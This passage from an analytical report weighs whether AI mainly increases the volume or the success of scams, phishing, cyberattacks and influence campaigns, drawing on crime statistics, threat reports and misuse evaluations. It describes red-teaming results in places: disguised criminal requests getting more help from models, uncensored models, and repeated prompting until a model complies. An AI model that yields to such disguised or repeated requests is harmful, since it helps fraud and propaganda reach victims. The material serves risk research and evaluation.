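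They had expected many deceptive fake videos but saw relatively few. AI mainly made tasks more efficient, such as translating material, turning text into video and varying the wording of posts. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a paid campaign when its captions are too similar. Operators in India still paid people to post, because labor was cheap, and used AI to give them different things to post. The scam compounds used AI in much the same way.

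The interviews show why people adopted AI but don't measure how much they gained from it. They also date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, when the tools were much weaker.

Some of the operations that the Taiwanese interviewees described aimed to take up attention rather than change anyone's mind. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared them to a cyberattack that overloads a website, because they crowd out other discussion before an election. The success of such an operation depends on the volume of posts, and the quality of each one hardly matters. A survey that measures changed opinions would not detect this harm.

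### How far the campaigns spread

Companies that catch influence operations can see how many people viewed or shared the posts, though not how many believed them. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined the company, published in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its original community.
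2. It either reaches several platforms or spreads to new communities on one platform.
3. It does both.
4. Mainstream media repeat its message.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It provokes a government response or other real-world action, or carries a serious risk of violence.

The yacht story from DC Weekly would rank high on this scale, but most of the operations that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 rank low. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin campaign that tried to stir up opposition to American data centers. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and it placed a related campaign about technology and tariffs in Category One.

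OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate operation, which promoted a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. The institute had its own index of national sovereignty that made Russia look good. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work, although another Russian operation, DC Weekly, had switched to AI three years earlier.

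Operators of a Russian network called Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of posts. OpenAI found that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. ChatGPT wrote both, so something else made the difference, and OpenAI thinks it was mainly the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

These reports are a biased sample because OpenAI sees only operations that use its models and can't describe the ones it failed to catch. It also has an interest in showing that it stops campaigns early. The low view counts suggest that using AI doesn't guarantee an audience, but finding out whether AI increased the audience would require comparing these operations with similar ones that didn't use it.

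### Is distribution the real limit?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay argue that producing content was never the main problem for propagandists. People already see far more political material than they can pay attention to, and they tend to choose sources they trust or agree with. Another million posts would mostly compete for the same attention, and even the messages people notice rarely change votes. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections at zero. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

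This is a strong argument against the fear that more text will mean more persuasion. It is a weaker argument against the fear that conversations with AI will persuade people, because most of the evidence concerns advertisements and other brief contact, and in surveys these conversations change opinions much more. But people have to have the conversations first, and both the Meta advertisements and the eight-week chatbot experiment suggest that they seldom will. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose debaters lost to the AI, also think exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) adds that exposure may be harder to get if people dislike the idea of an AI trying to persuade them.

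Daepp and colleagues explain the shortage of deceptive fakes differently. The Indian creators they interviewed feared lawsuits and reputational damage. A foreign operator with disposable accounts has much less to fear, so restraint among domestic campaigners is weak evidence of how such an operator will behave. Operators can also buy distribution, because some content farms build an audience with harmless posts and then sell access to it.

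AI might also handle distribution. A group of AI agents could run many accounts that reply to each other, share each other's posts and drop messages that aren't working. This could look like a popular movement to real users and to the algorithms that recommend posts. Dash and colleagues' finding on perceived agreement suggests one way this might influence people, although that effect was small enough to be uncertain.

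*IO Factory* (2026) simulates this kind of campaign from start to finish. It puts coordinated agents on an artificial social network, tracks which simulated civilians see their posts, and compares changes in the civilians' views with those in a matched run. A safety benchmark such as *InfoOps Bench* (2026), by contrast, tests AI models. The agents in *IO Factory* could carry out whole campaigns, but the civilians' responses follow rules that the researchers chose, and the paper states that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation therefore can't show whether real people would follow these accounts, or whether a real platform would remove them first.

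The largest operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report still relied heavily on people. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement described hundreds of staff running thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, with some help from Chinese AI models. Agents could probably do much of that work for far less money. But the accounts would still need real followers, which seem harder to get than text, judging by the Rybar posts.

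## What do crime and security records show?

The experiments above mostly involved volunteers or paid participants. Crime and security records cover real attacks, and far more of them, but they were not designed to separate scale from quality. It therefore helps to work out how each effect would appear in the records before examining them.

| Main effect of AI | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per victim | Total losses |
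|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Up | Flat or down | Flat | Up |
| Quality | Flat | Up | Flat | Up |
| Harm per success | Flat | Flat | Up | Up |

The success rate can fall in the first row because easier attempts lead attackers to try less promising targets. Total losses rise in every row, so a record year for losses doesn't show which effect caused it. Losses per attempt are more useful, but they rise whether scams fool more people or each victim loses more. An analyst therefore needs the number of attempts, the number of victims and the amount lost, and none of the sources below has all three.

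### More scams that disappear sooner

*Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Akamai, an internet security company, and its partner Bolster AI detected about 3.2 million online scams in July to September 2025 and 6.4 million in April to June 2026. These include fake shops, investment scams and payment fraud. Phishing, which Akamai counts separately, rose by 61%.

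These figures count detected attempts, not the success rate or the harm per success. The count also rises when detection improves. If Bolster AI went from catching 40% of scams to 60%, the doubling in detections would mean the true number of scams grew by only a third.

By contrast, the APWG (2026), an industry coalition against phishing, observed little change in phishing attacks, with 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The periods covered by the two organizations overlap only in the second half of 2025, so both could be right. They also agree that other scams have been growing faster than phishing.

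Phishing campaigns have become much shorter as well. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived*, Akamai found that the average campaign lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026. This matters for interpreting the 61% rise, because

> phishing online at any moment = new phishing per day × average lifespan

With 1.61 times as much new phishing lasting 0.46 times as long, there would be about 27% less phishing online at any moment. The estimate is rough because the two changes cover slightly different periods and Akamai may count detections and campaigns differently. If it is roughly right, phishers could be making many more attempts mainly to replace the ones that go offline.

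Akamai attributes the shorter average lifespan to attackers using AI to change their sites quickly, sometimes putting up replacements within hours of a takedown. If attackers move before anyone blocks their sites, each message might be more likely to succeed. But defenders also use AI to investigate phishing sites faster, which would shorten the average lifespan too, and campaigns cut short by a takedown should catch fewer victims.

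### Complaints, losses and large losses

In the US, the FBI collects reports from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, collects them in a separate database. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was its first with annual losses above $20 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the number of IC3 complaints for 2024 and 2025, and ASIS International gives the FBI's loss figure for 2024. The FTC's figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) and, for 2024 losses, AARP.

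| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| FBI losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| FBI loss per complaint | $19,300 | $20,700 | +7% |
| FTC reports | 2.6 million | 3.0 million | +15% |
| FTC losses | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion | +27% |
| FTC loss per report | $4,800 | $5,300 | +10% |

The FTC's database collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its reported losses to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice.

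On a log scale, growth in the number of complaints accounts for 70% of the rise in losses reported to the FBI, and growth in the average loss accounts for 30%. These percentages don't separate scale from quality, because complaints rise when criminals make more attempts, when more attempts succeed, or when victims become more willing to report. The average loss is only a rough measure of harm per successful attempt, because many people who complain have lost nothing.

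About a million people complained to the FTC in 2025 about imposter scams, in which someone poses as a bank or a government agency, and roughly four in five of them had lost no money (Quartz, 2026). Total losses were $3.5 billion, so the other roughly 200,000 people lost an average of about $17,500. Their median loss was only $700, which means that a small number of very large losses made up most of the total.

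An FTC official testified that reported fraud losses had risen nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people were reporting losses of $100,000 or more (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2026). This suggests a shift towards scams that do more harm when they succeed. AI might have contributed, but the trend began before ChatGPT existed.

The FBI's 2025 data also include its first count of complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $39,900 each. That is close to the average loss of $39,100 for the roughly 453,000 complaints that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud. It is almost double the average for all complaints, but that average includes many reports of phishing and other incidents that may have cost the person nothing.

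The mix of scams also differs. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of AI-related losses. They account for about half of all cyber-enabled fraud losses. Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI, so this difference alone would raise the average loss in AI-related complaints.

The FBI warns that its AI figures could be too low. A victim who believed a chatbot was a person has no reason to mention AI, though another might blame AI for a message that a person wrote. Only 2% of complaints mentioned AI, and that share is probably a better measure of how often victims noticed AI than of how often criminals used it.

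### The missing attempts

Suppose imposters contacted 100 million people in 2025 and 200,000 of them lost money. The success rate would be 0.2%. If they had contacted a billion people and the same number had lost money, it would be 0.02%. The FTC could receive the same complaints in both cases, because hardly anyone reports a scam text they ignored. So the share of complainants who reported a loss, one in five, is not even a rough estimate of the success rate.

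An analyst might try to fill the gap by dividing the FBI's losses by another organization's count of attempts, but the result depends on which count is used. Akamai's scam detections doubled while losses rose 26%, so losses per attempt fell 37%, which looks like the scale row in the table above. The APWG's count of phishing attacks rose 1%, so losses per attempt rose 24%, which looks like an increase in quality or harm per success. Scale's log share of the increase in losses is about 300% with Akamai's count and 5% with the APWG's.

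Neither calculation is sound. Akamai's count covers different months from the FBI's, and the APWG's covers only phishing, while the FBI's loss figures cover every kind of online crime. But someone who saw only one calculation could easily find it convincing.

Crime records also miss many successful crimes. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an AARP survey in which 41% of adults said that criminals had stolen and fraudulently used their money or sensitive information. Only 21% of those victims had reported it to local police. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, but an increase from 12% to 14% in the share of victims who complain would produce the same rise without any change in crime.

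The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for this. Its estimate of the true losses in 2025, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is about seven times what people reported to the FBI. Its estimates for cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported losses, so the group appears to have used the same multiplier for everything. That may give a reasonable idea of the total, but it can't show whether reporting has changed or whether victims of AI scams report less often than others.

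Surveys reach people who never complained, but the usual questions don't measure how often each attempt succeeds. According to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* (2026), a Consumer Reports study found that attacks and scams had targeted nine in ten Americans and that 17% had lost money. So about one in five of those targeted had lost money at some point. If each of them had received 1,000 scam messages and fallen for at most one, about 0.02% of the messages would have succeeded.

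The survey result that looks most like a quality effect comes from the security company F-Secure. Its *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026) found that 52% of scam victims lost money, more than double the share a year earlier. But this is a share of victims, not attempts, so it would rise if people who lost nothing became less likely to call themselves victims, even if scams were no more convincing.

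### Crypto scammers who pay for AI

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, compared scam operations linked to purchases of AI tools with scam operations that had no such link. According to Investment Executive, it identified the purchases through payments on a blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transfers. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives the revenue per operation and the number of transfers, and Tom's Hardware gives the daily revenue.

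| | Linked to AI vendors | No link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives $138 per transfer for the operations linked to AI and $133 for the others. At face value, the AI-linked operations earned more almost entirely because they received more payments. On a log scale, the number of transfers accounts for 98% of the difference in daily revenue.

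This division is unreliable, though, because the daily revenues are medians and the transfers are averages, according to an account of the findings on the website of Binance, a crypto exchange. Chainalysis also puts the average scam loss in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times the result of the division. The two groups may well have received payments of similar size, but these figures aren't enough to show it.

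Even a correct count of payments would not separate scale from quality. An operation might receive nine times as many payments because it approached nine times as many people, because people were nine times as likely to pay, or because each victim paid more often. In a passage that Binance quotes, Chainalysis concludes that AI helps scammers "reach and manage more victims simultaneously" and makes scams more persuasive. The first conclusion is plausible, but these figures do not support the second, because a blockchain does not record the people who refused to pay.

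Successful criminals may also be more likely to buy AI. If the gangs already making $3.2 million bought AI tools and the gangs making $719,000 did not, Chainalysis would have found the same 4.5-fold difference even if the tools did nothing. Chainalysis is also probably more likely to spot purchases by large gangs, which tend to have more wallets to trace. But many gangs in the comparison group surely use free chatbots or pay for AI by card, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction and make AI look less useful than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

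Chainalysis's figures changed in a similar way to the FTC's. The average loss in crypto scams rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis estimated total losses at $17 billion for 2025. Its first estimate for 2024 was $9.9 billion. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, the number of payments roughly halved, from about 12.7 million to 6.2 million, and total losses would have grown entirely because each successful scam took more money. But Chainalysis raises its totals for past years as it identifies more scammers' wallets, so comparing any recent year with the one before is risky.

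### How much spam does AI write?

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda describes the results in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). By the end of the study period, AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

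The researchers had to infer AI use from the text. They assumed that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and checked how often their detectors wrongly flagged those emails. This is a sensible way to measure false alarms, but it can't show how many AI-written emails the detectors missed in 2025. Detectors also can't easily tell whether AI wrote an email from scratch or corrected a person's draft. Estimates vary a lot between sources. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one from the security company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails use AI.

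The share of emails written by AI also does not measure how much the total grew. If AI wrote half of all spam, the total could be unchanged if spammers had stopped writing that much themselves, or roughly doubled if all the AI-written spam was additional. As long as people are not writing more spam themselves than they used to, AI could have multiplied the volume of spam by at most 2.04 and of business email compromise by at most 1.16. These limits apply to the emails in the dataset as of April 2025, when AI use was still rising.

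The study also found that the AI-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language. They did not convey significantly more urgency, a common way of making people act without thinking. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies.

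"Quality" here means better writing. It might raise the success rate, but the researchers didn't measure how many recipients clicked or paid. In the Braunschweig trial, AI-written and human-written generic emails had similar click rates, so better writing is weak evidence of more success. Criminals use AI more widely in spam than in targeted fraud, which fits the idea that they want it for volume. But they might also have been slower to trust it with an email that could bring in a large transfer.

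### Old weaknesses, found faster

In AI-assisted hacking, an attempt is an attack on a computer system rather than a message to a person. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers software that lets AI agents search for security holes and exploit them. The agency had seen such attacks increase markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, cost little and never needed a break. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The NCSC said ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

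A more thorough search means more attempts, but it can also raise the success rate, depending on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a company has 1,000 places that might have a weakness, and one of them has a forgotten password. A person who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, while an AI agent that checks all 1,000 will find it. If each check is an attempt, AI makes 20 times as many attempts and the success rate is still 0.1%. If each company attacked is an attempt, the success rate rises from 5% to 100%. The NCSC's example of a forgotten key that AI can find in minutes could be counted either way.

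The assessment draws on incidents that organizations noticed and reported, so it covers some attempts and some successes but doesn't provide a success rate or measure losses. The NCSC also says that the AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, so their share of known attacks may be higher than their share of all attacks. AI-assisted attacks could also rise without an increase in total attacks, because attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand. Three weeks before the assessment, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered weaknesses.

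### Could the records settle the question?

Crime and security records support a claim about scale better than one about quality, mostly because attempts leave traces that defenders can count. It is reasonable to believe that many criminals use AI and that the number of scams has risen. Nobody has shown from these records how many of the extra scams would not have happened without AI.

The records neither confirm nor rule out that AI makes attempts more likely to succeed. Even a large effect could be hard to see in them. If AI helped with a tenth of scams and doubled the success rate of those scams, the number of victims would rise by 10%. Complaints to the FBI rose by more than that in 2025, and a modest change in the share of victims who report could hide the increase completely.

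## Which effect do current AI evaluations and risk models capture?

Crime records show what attackers have already done, so governments and researchers also test AI models directly. They ask a model for help with a scam or a propaganda campaign and grade the answers. These tests mostly measure whether a model will help and how usable its help is, which comes before any effect on scale or quality. Risk models go further by estimating each factor in the harm formula, but they rely heavily on judgement.

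### 20,088 requests for help with fraud

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a large fraud test in February 2026. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, researching targets, faking identities, dealing with the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. Half of the conversations stated the criminal purpose openly, and the rest disguised it, for example as preparation for a security presentation.

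OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two scales, which the researchers had developed with fraud and law-enforcement experts.

| Grade | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | What a basic search would find |
| 3 | Tailored draft that needs more work | Information organized more efficiently than by manual research |
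| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed instructions, including troubleshooting |
| 5 | Tool that works under human supervision | New insights and hard-to-find details |
| 6 | Tool that works almost unsupervised | Predictions of future developments |

For actionability, 88.5% of answers got a 1 or 2, and 5.6% got a 4 or higher. For information access, 67.5% got a 1 or 2. Disguising the purpose raised the average grade by 0.86 for actionability and 1.20 for information. The most helpful models included two "uncensored" ones, which outside developers had retrained not to refuse. These two gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers.

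The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for the public, concludes that text-based models provide "limited operational uplift for fraud". The paper's own conclusion covers only uplift from giving information to people who make little effort to get around safeguards.

The newest model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several others date from 2024. The test also covered only text. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the test left out agentic tools, which can carry out a series of actions on their own.

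### What the grades leave out

Grading a single AI answer does not measure how many messages AI helps a scammer send. If a scammer uses AI only to send more messages of the same quality, a grader who read one of them would find only what the scammer could have written without help.

The fraud test does measure scale to a limited extent. A score of 3 for information access means the model saved the criminal some research time, and about a third of answers scored at least 3. But the score is the same whether the model saved five minutes or five days. The top two scores for actionability are for automation, which could greatly increase volume, but very few answers received them. Mai and colleagues explain that these scores required models to carry out tasks by themselves, which the models they tested couldn't do. The low scores are less reassuring now that attackers are using AI agents to break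 into computer systems.

An average grade is also a poor measure of how much a model helps an attacker who needs only one good answer. If 22.5% of an uncensored model's answers are ready to use, a criminal who keeps asking will get one after four or five tries on average, and can then send the same text to 10,000 people. It would take longer if the model handled some requests badly every time. The average matters more for someone who uses AI to hold live conversations, because they need a usable reply at every turn.

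The low grades are still evidence against a large effect from the models with safeguards. A refusal saves a criminal no time, so a model that refused every request would add neither scale nor quality. But the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly used ChatGPT to translate and polish their messages. There is little reason for a model to refuse such requests, and no single translation would look like dangerous assistance.

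The test also didn't measure quality in the sense of a success rate. Nobody received the messages, and a message that is ready to send might fool no one. The comparison with a web search relies on experts' judgment of what a search would turn up, because no group of people did the same tasks with a search engine. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that tests of what models can do may misjudge the risk if they ignore lower costs, barriers to entry and scalability, and their own test leaves out these factors.

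### Propaganda on request

*InfoOps Bench*, from July 2026, tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each week its software picks 50 harmful claims from media and social media accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It then asks 17 models to write a social media post promoting each claim, using four prompts that range from a plain request to one that has the model play a news influencer. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's small Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

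The best and worst models differ greatly in how often they comply, but this might have little effect on how much propaganda an operator can produce. Suppose each request costs a tenth of a cent and the operator keeps asking until a model complies. At these compliance rates, a usable post costs about 0.11 cents from Ministral and 1.1 cents from Claude Haiku. A post costs 50 cents if a person who earns $6 an hour spends five minutes writing it, so either model would cut the cost by a factor of at least 45. The true cost of using Claude Haiku is probably higher, because it may refuse some claims every time and the company may ban an account that keeps asking, but the operator can use Ministral instead.

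The benchmark also records whether a model makes a claim more harmful, which the three Ministral models did in 62% to 67% of their responses. In an earlier run, one of them invented a detail about turning deadly pathogens into weapons. Making a claim more harmful is closest to an increase in harm per success, because a reader who believes the new version believes something worse. It isn't evidence of a quality effect, since a more extreme claim may well convince fewer people. According to its creators, the benchmark measures a model's propensity for use in a campaign, not its effectiveness at changing beliefs.

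Focusing on harmful claims also leaves out most of what some operations publish. Most of DC Weekly's articles, for example, were ordinary news that made the site look real. A model could refuse every harmful claim in *InfoOps Bench* and still write this filler. To check whether models were avoiding politics altogether, the benchmark includes 50 harmless political claims, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Every model wrote acceptable posts for at least 70% of them, which also suggests that filler is easy to get.

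Some operations may not need human readers. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 websites in 2024, and some investigators suspect the aim was to get Russian claims into chatbots' training data and answers. If so, volume probably matters far more than how persuasive each article is.

### Why capability thresholds favor quality

AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar limitation. According to Murray and colleagues, a company typically chooses a level of dangerous capability in advance, tests whether a new model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. The company often publishes the results in a system card, a report about the model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reports that the model solved about 99% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

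Capability testing suits dangers where the main question is whether an attacker can do something at all, but fraud and propaganda usually require no new ability. If a model wrote the same scam messages as its predecessor at a hundredth of the price, its score on a capability test would not change, even though the scale effect could be huge. Murray and colleagues object more broadly that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

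### Nine cyberattacks, four factors

Their alternative, published in December 2025, is a set of risk models that estimate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per attack separately. They define two kinds of uplift as ratios:

> volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker without AI)

> efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success without AI

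They also look for "target uplift", in which AI lets attackers move on to larger, richer or better-defended victims. Target uplift has no formula, and it can lower the success rate while raising the harm per success.

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from an amateur to a state's best hackers. The last column gives the change in total risk with the best AI of October 2025.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Total risk with AI |
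|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and mid-sized firms | Phishing, then redirecting the payment of a real invoice | Largest rise |
| One to three people | Organizations with sensitive data | Logging in with bought passwords, then extortion | Rise |
| One to three people | Small and mid-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Rise |
| Crime syndicate | Banks, retailers and telecom firms | Overloading a service with traffic | Rise |
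| Gang of about ten | Small and mid-sized firms | Ransomware | Rise |
| Gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Fall |
| State-level hackers | Regional power company | Sabotage | Rise |
| State-level hackers | Major power company | Sabotage | Rise |
| A leading state's top unit | Weapons maker | Espionage | Fall |

Each model starts from a baseline without useful AI. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the baseline is 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year. With a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the total damage is roughly $100 million a year. The success rate is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, such as getting into the network and moving through it, because the attack fails if any step fails.

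Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking task. They assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, with no refusals. The AI Security Institute mostly tested models with their safeguards in place. This difference largely explains why the Institute found little help for fraud, while Murray and colleagues found the largest rise in phishing.

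### Did neither effect dominate?

Murray and colleagues used log shares to divide the change in risk among the four factors. No factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could make almost no difference in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The estimators thought gangs would lack the infrastructure for many more attacks and would face a greater risk of getting caught.

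Scale could still matter more than quality, because it consists of two of the four factors. If the number of attackers accounted for 30% of an increase, attempts per attacker for 25%, the success rate for 35% and damage for 10%, the success rate would be the largest single factor, but scale would account for 55%.

Among the scenarios, volume uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the password scenario, the best AI of the time didn't improve the probability of success, so the rise in total risk must have come from more attacks or more damage per attack. In the phishing scenario, both volume and efficacy rose. The estimators mentioned that AI could write personalized emails and process information about targets, which could make phishing cheaper or more convincing.

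Evidence for target uplift was mixed. With AI, more ransomware gangs attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. Large power companies had a bigger increase in attackers than small ones, but a smaller increase in successful attacks.

These are all estimates of what would happen, not observations of attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

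### The simulated experts

Most of the estimates came from simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to play five roles, such as a malware analyst. The researchers used only simulated experts for eight of the nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers. For the remaining scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, nine human cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

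The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the humans'. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

This gap could heavily bias the split against scale. Suppose human experts expect AI to increase the number of gangs from 10 to 40, while simulated experts expect an increase to 12, which is 70% lower. Both expect the success rate to rise by half, and nothing else changes. Scale's log share is then 77% on the human estimates and 31% on the simulated ones. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the published attributions overstate quality's share and understate scale's. They would also understate the share from harm per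 success, since damage is one of the quantities.

Even with a close match on probabilities, small errors can compound, because the success rate is the product of several of them. In the ransomware scenario, experts estimated probabilities for five steps that affect the success rate. If the simulated figure were 6% too low at every step, the overall success rate would be 27% too low. That would understate quality's share of the uplift, though errors in different directions would partly cancel out.

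The human estimates may be wrong too. People disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and one estimated a quantity with AI at a third of the baseline, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline. Some expected AI to save gangs most of the time they spend finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Others doubted that gangs would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. They also pointed out that technical skill isn't the main barrier for newcomers. LockBit, a group that rents out ransomware, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't help them raise.

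A quirk of the simulated estimates could also make a factor appear to fall when nobody expected it to. The models use averages, and for a quantity they calculate the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

> average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 200 but could range from 50 to 1,000, which gives an average of 308. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 220, with a range of 100 to 400, which gives an average of 230. The expert expected a 10% increase, but the model records a 25% fall. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and they think this partly explains the falls in risk for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The problem especially affects estimates of quantities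 because, unlike probabilities, quantities have no upper limit.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated experts are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates and keep up with changing threats. Human experts would take months to provide the many estimates needed for nine models with several levels of AI capability. But adding more simulated estimates doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

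The models also treat the factors as independent. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of such models on the forum LessWrong, calls this a limiting assumption and gives the example of attacks becoming more frequent once criminals realize attacks are profitable. The models include those extra attacks only if the experts thought of them when making their estimates.

### Hacking scores as a guide to phishing

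Another weakness of the phishing result is that its benchmarks don't test social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. The estimates for every scenario rely on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and BountyBench, which tests whether AI can find, exploit or fix real software flaws. The estimators therefore had to judge how well an AI would deceive an accountant from how well it could solve hacking problems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

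In the workshop, the human experts had the same difficulty with ransom negotiations. Some argued that a model's coding skill used to indicate its other skills reasonably well, but that newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work and not much better at writing. An AI could then improve greatly on both benchmarks without writing more convincing emails, and the risk model would probably overestimate the quality effect. It would underestimate that effect for a model that was persuasive but poor at hacking.

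The benchmarks are also a poor guide to scale. Their scores, like other capability scores, don't include the cost of running the AI, so the estimated number of attacks would not change if a much cheaper model got the same score.

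## How should a study measure each effect separately?

A randomized trial can replace much of this guesswork. Researchers recruit people to play attackers, give a random half of them AI, and record what each attempt costs and how often it works. None of the scam or phishing studies described so far does all of this, but several do parts of it.

### Who plays the attacker?

Real scammers won't enroll in a trial, so researchers need stand-ins. Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), in *Creative Persuasion*, paid 105 people to play phishers. Each wrote eight emails, spending 200 points to launch each one and earning points that converted into a cash bonus. Another 340 people then handled the emails in a simulated inbox that also contained ordinary ones. The experiment predates chatbots, but it would be easy to add a group that uses AI.

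A new trial should pay attackers for actual successes. In the earlier trial, the largest reward came from a random draw, whether or not the email would have fooled anyone, so the phishers couldn't learn what worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants perform.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, show how to run a randomized trial with skilled attackers. They matched 40 penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, into 20 pairs with similar experience, and gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of the same network, which makes this a fixed-effort comparison. The testers with AI found more security weaknesses and reached more machines, although a tester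 without AI had the highest individual score.

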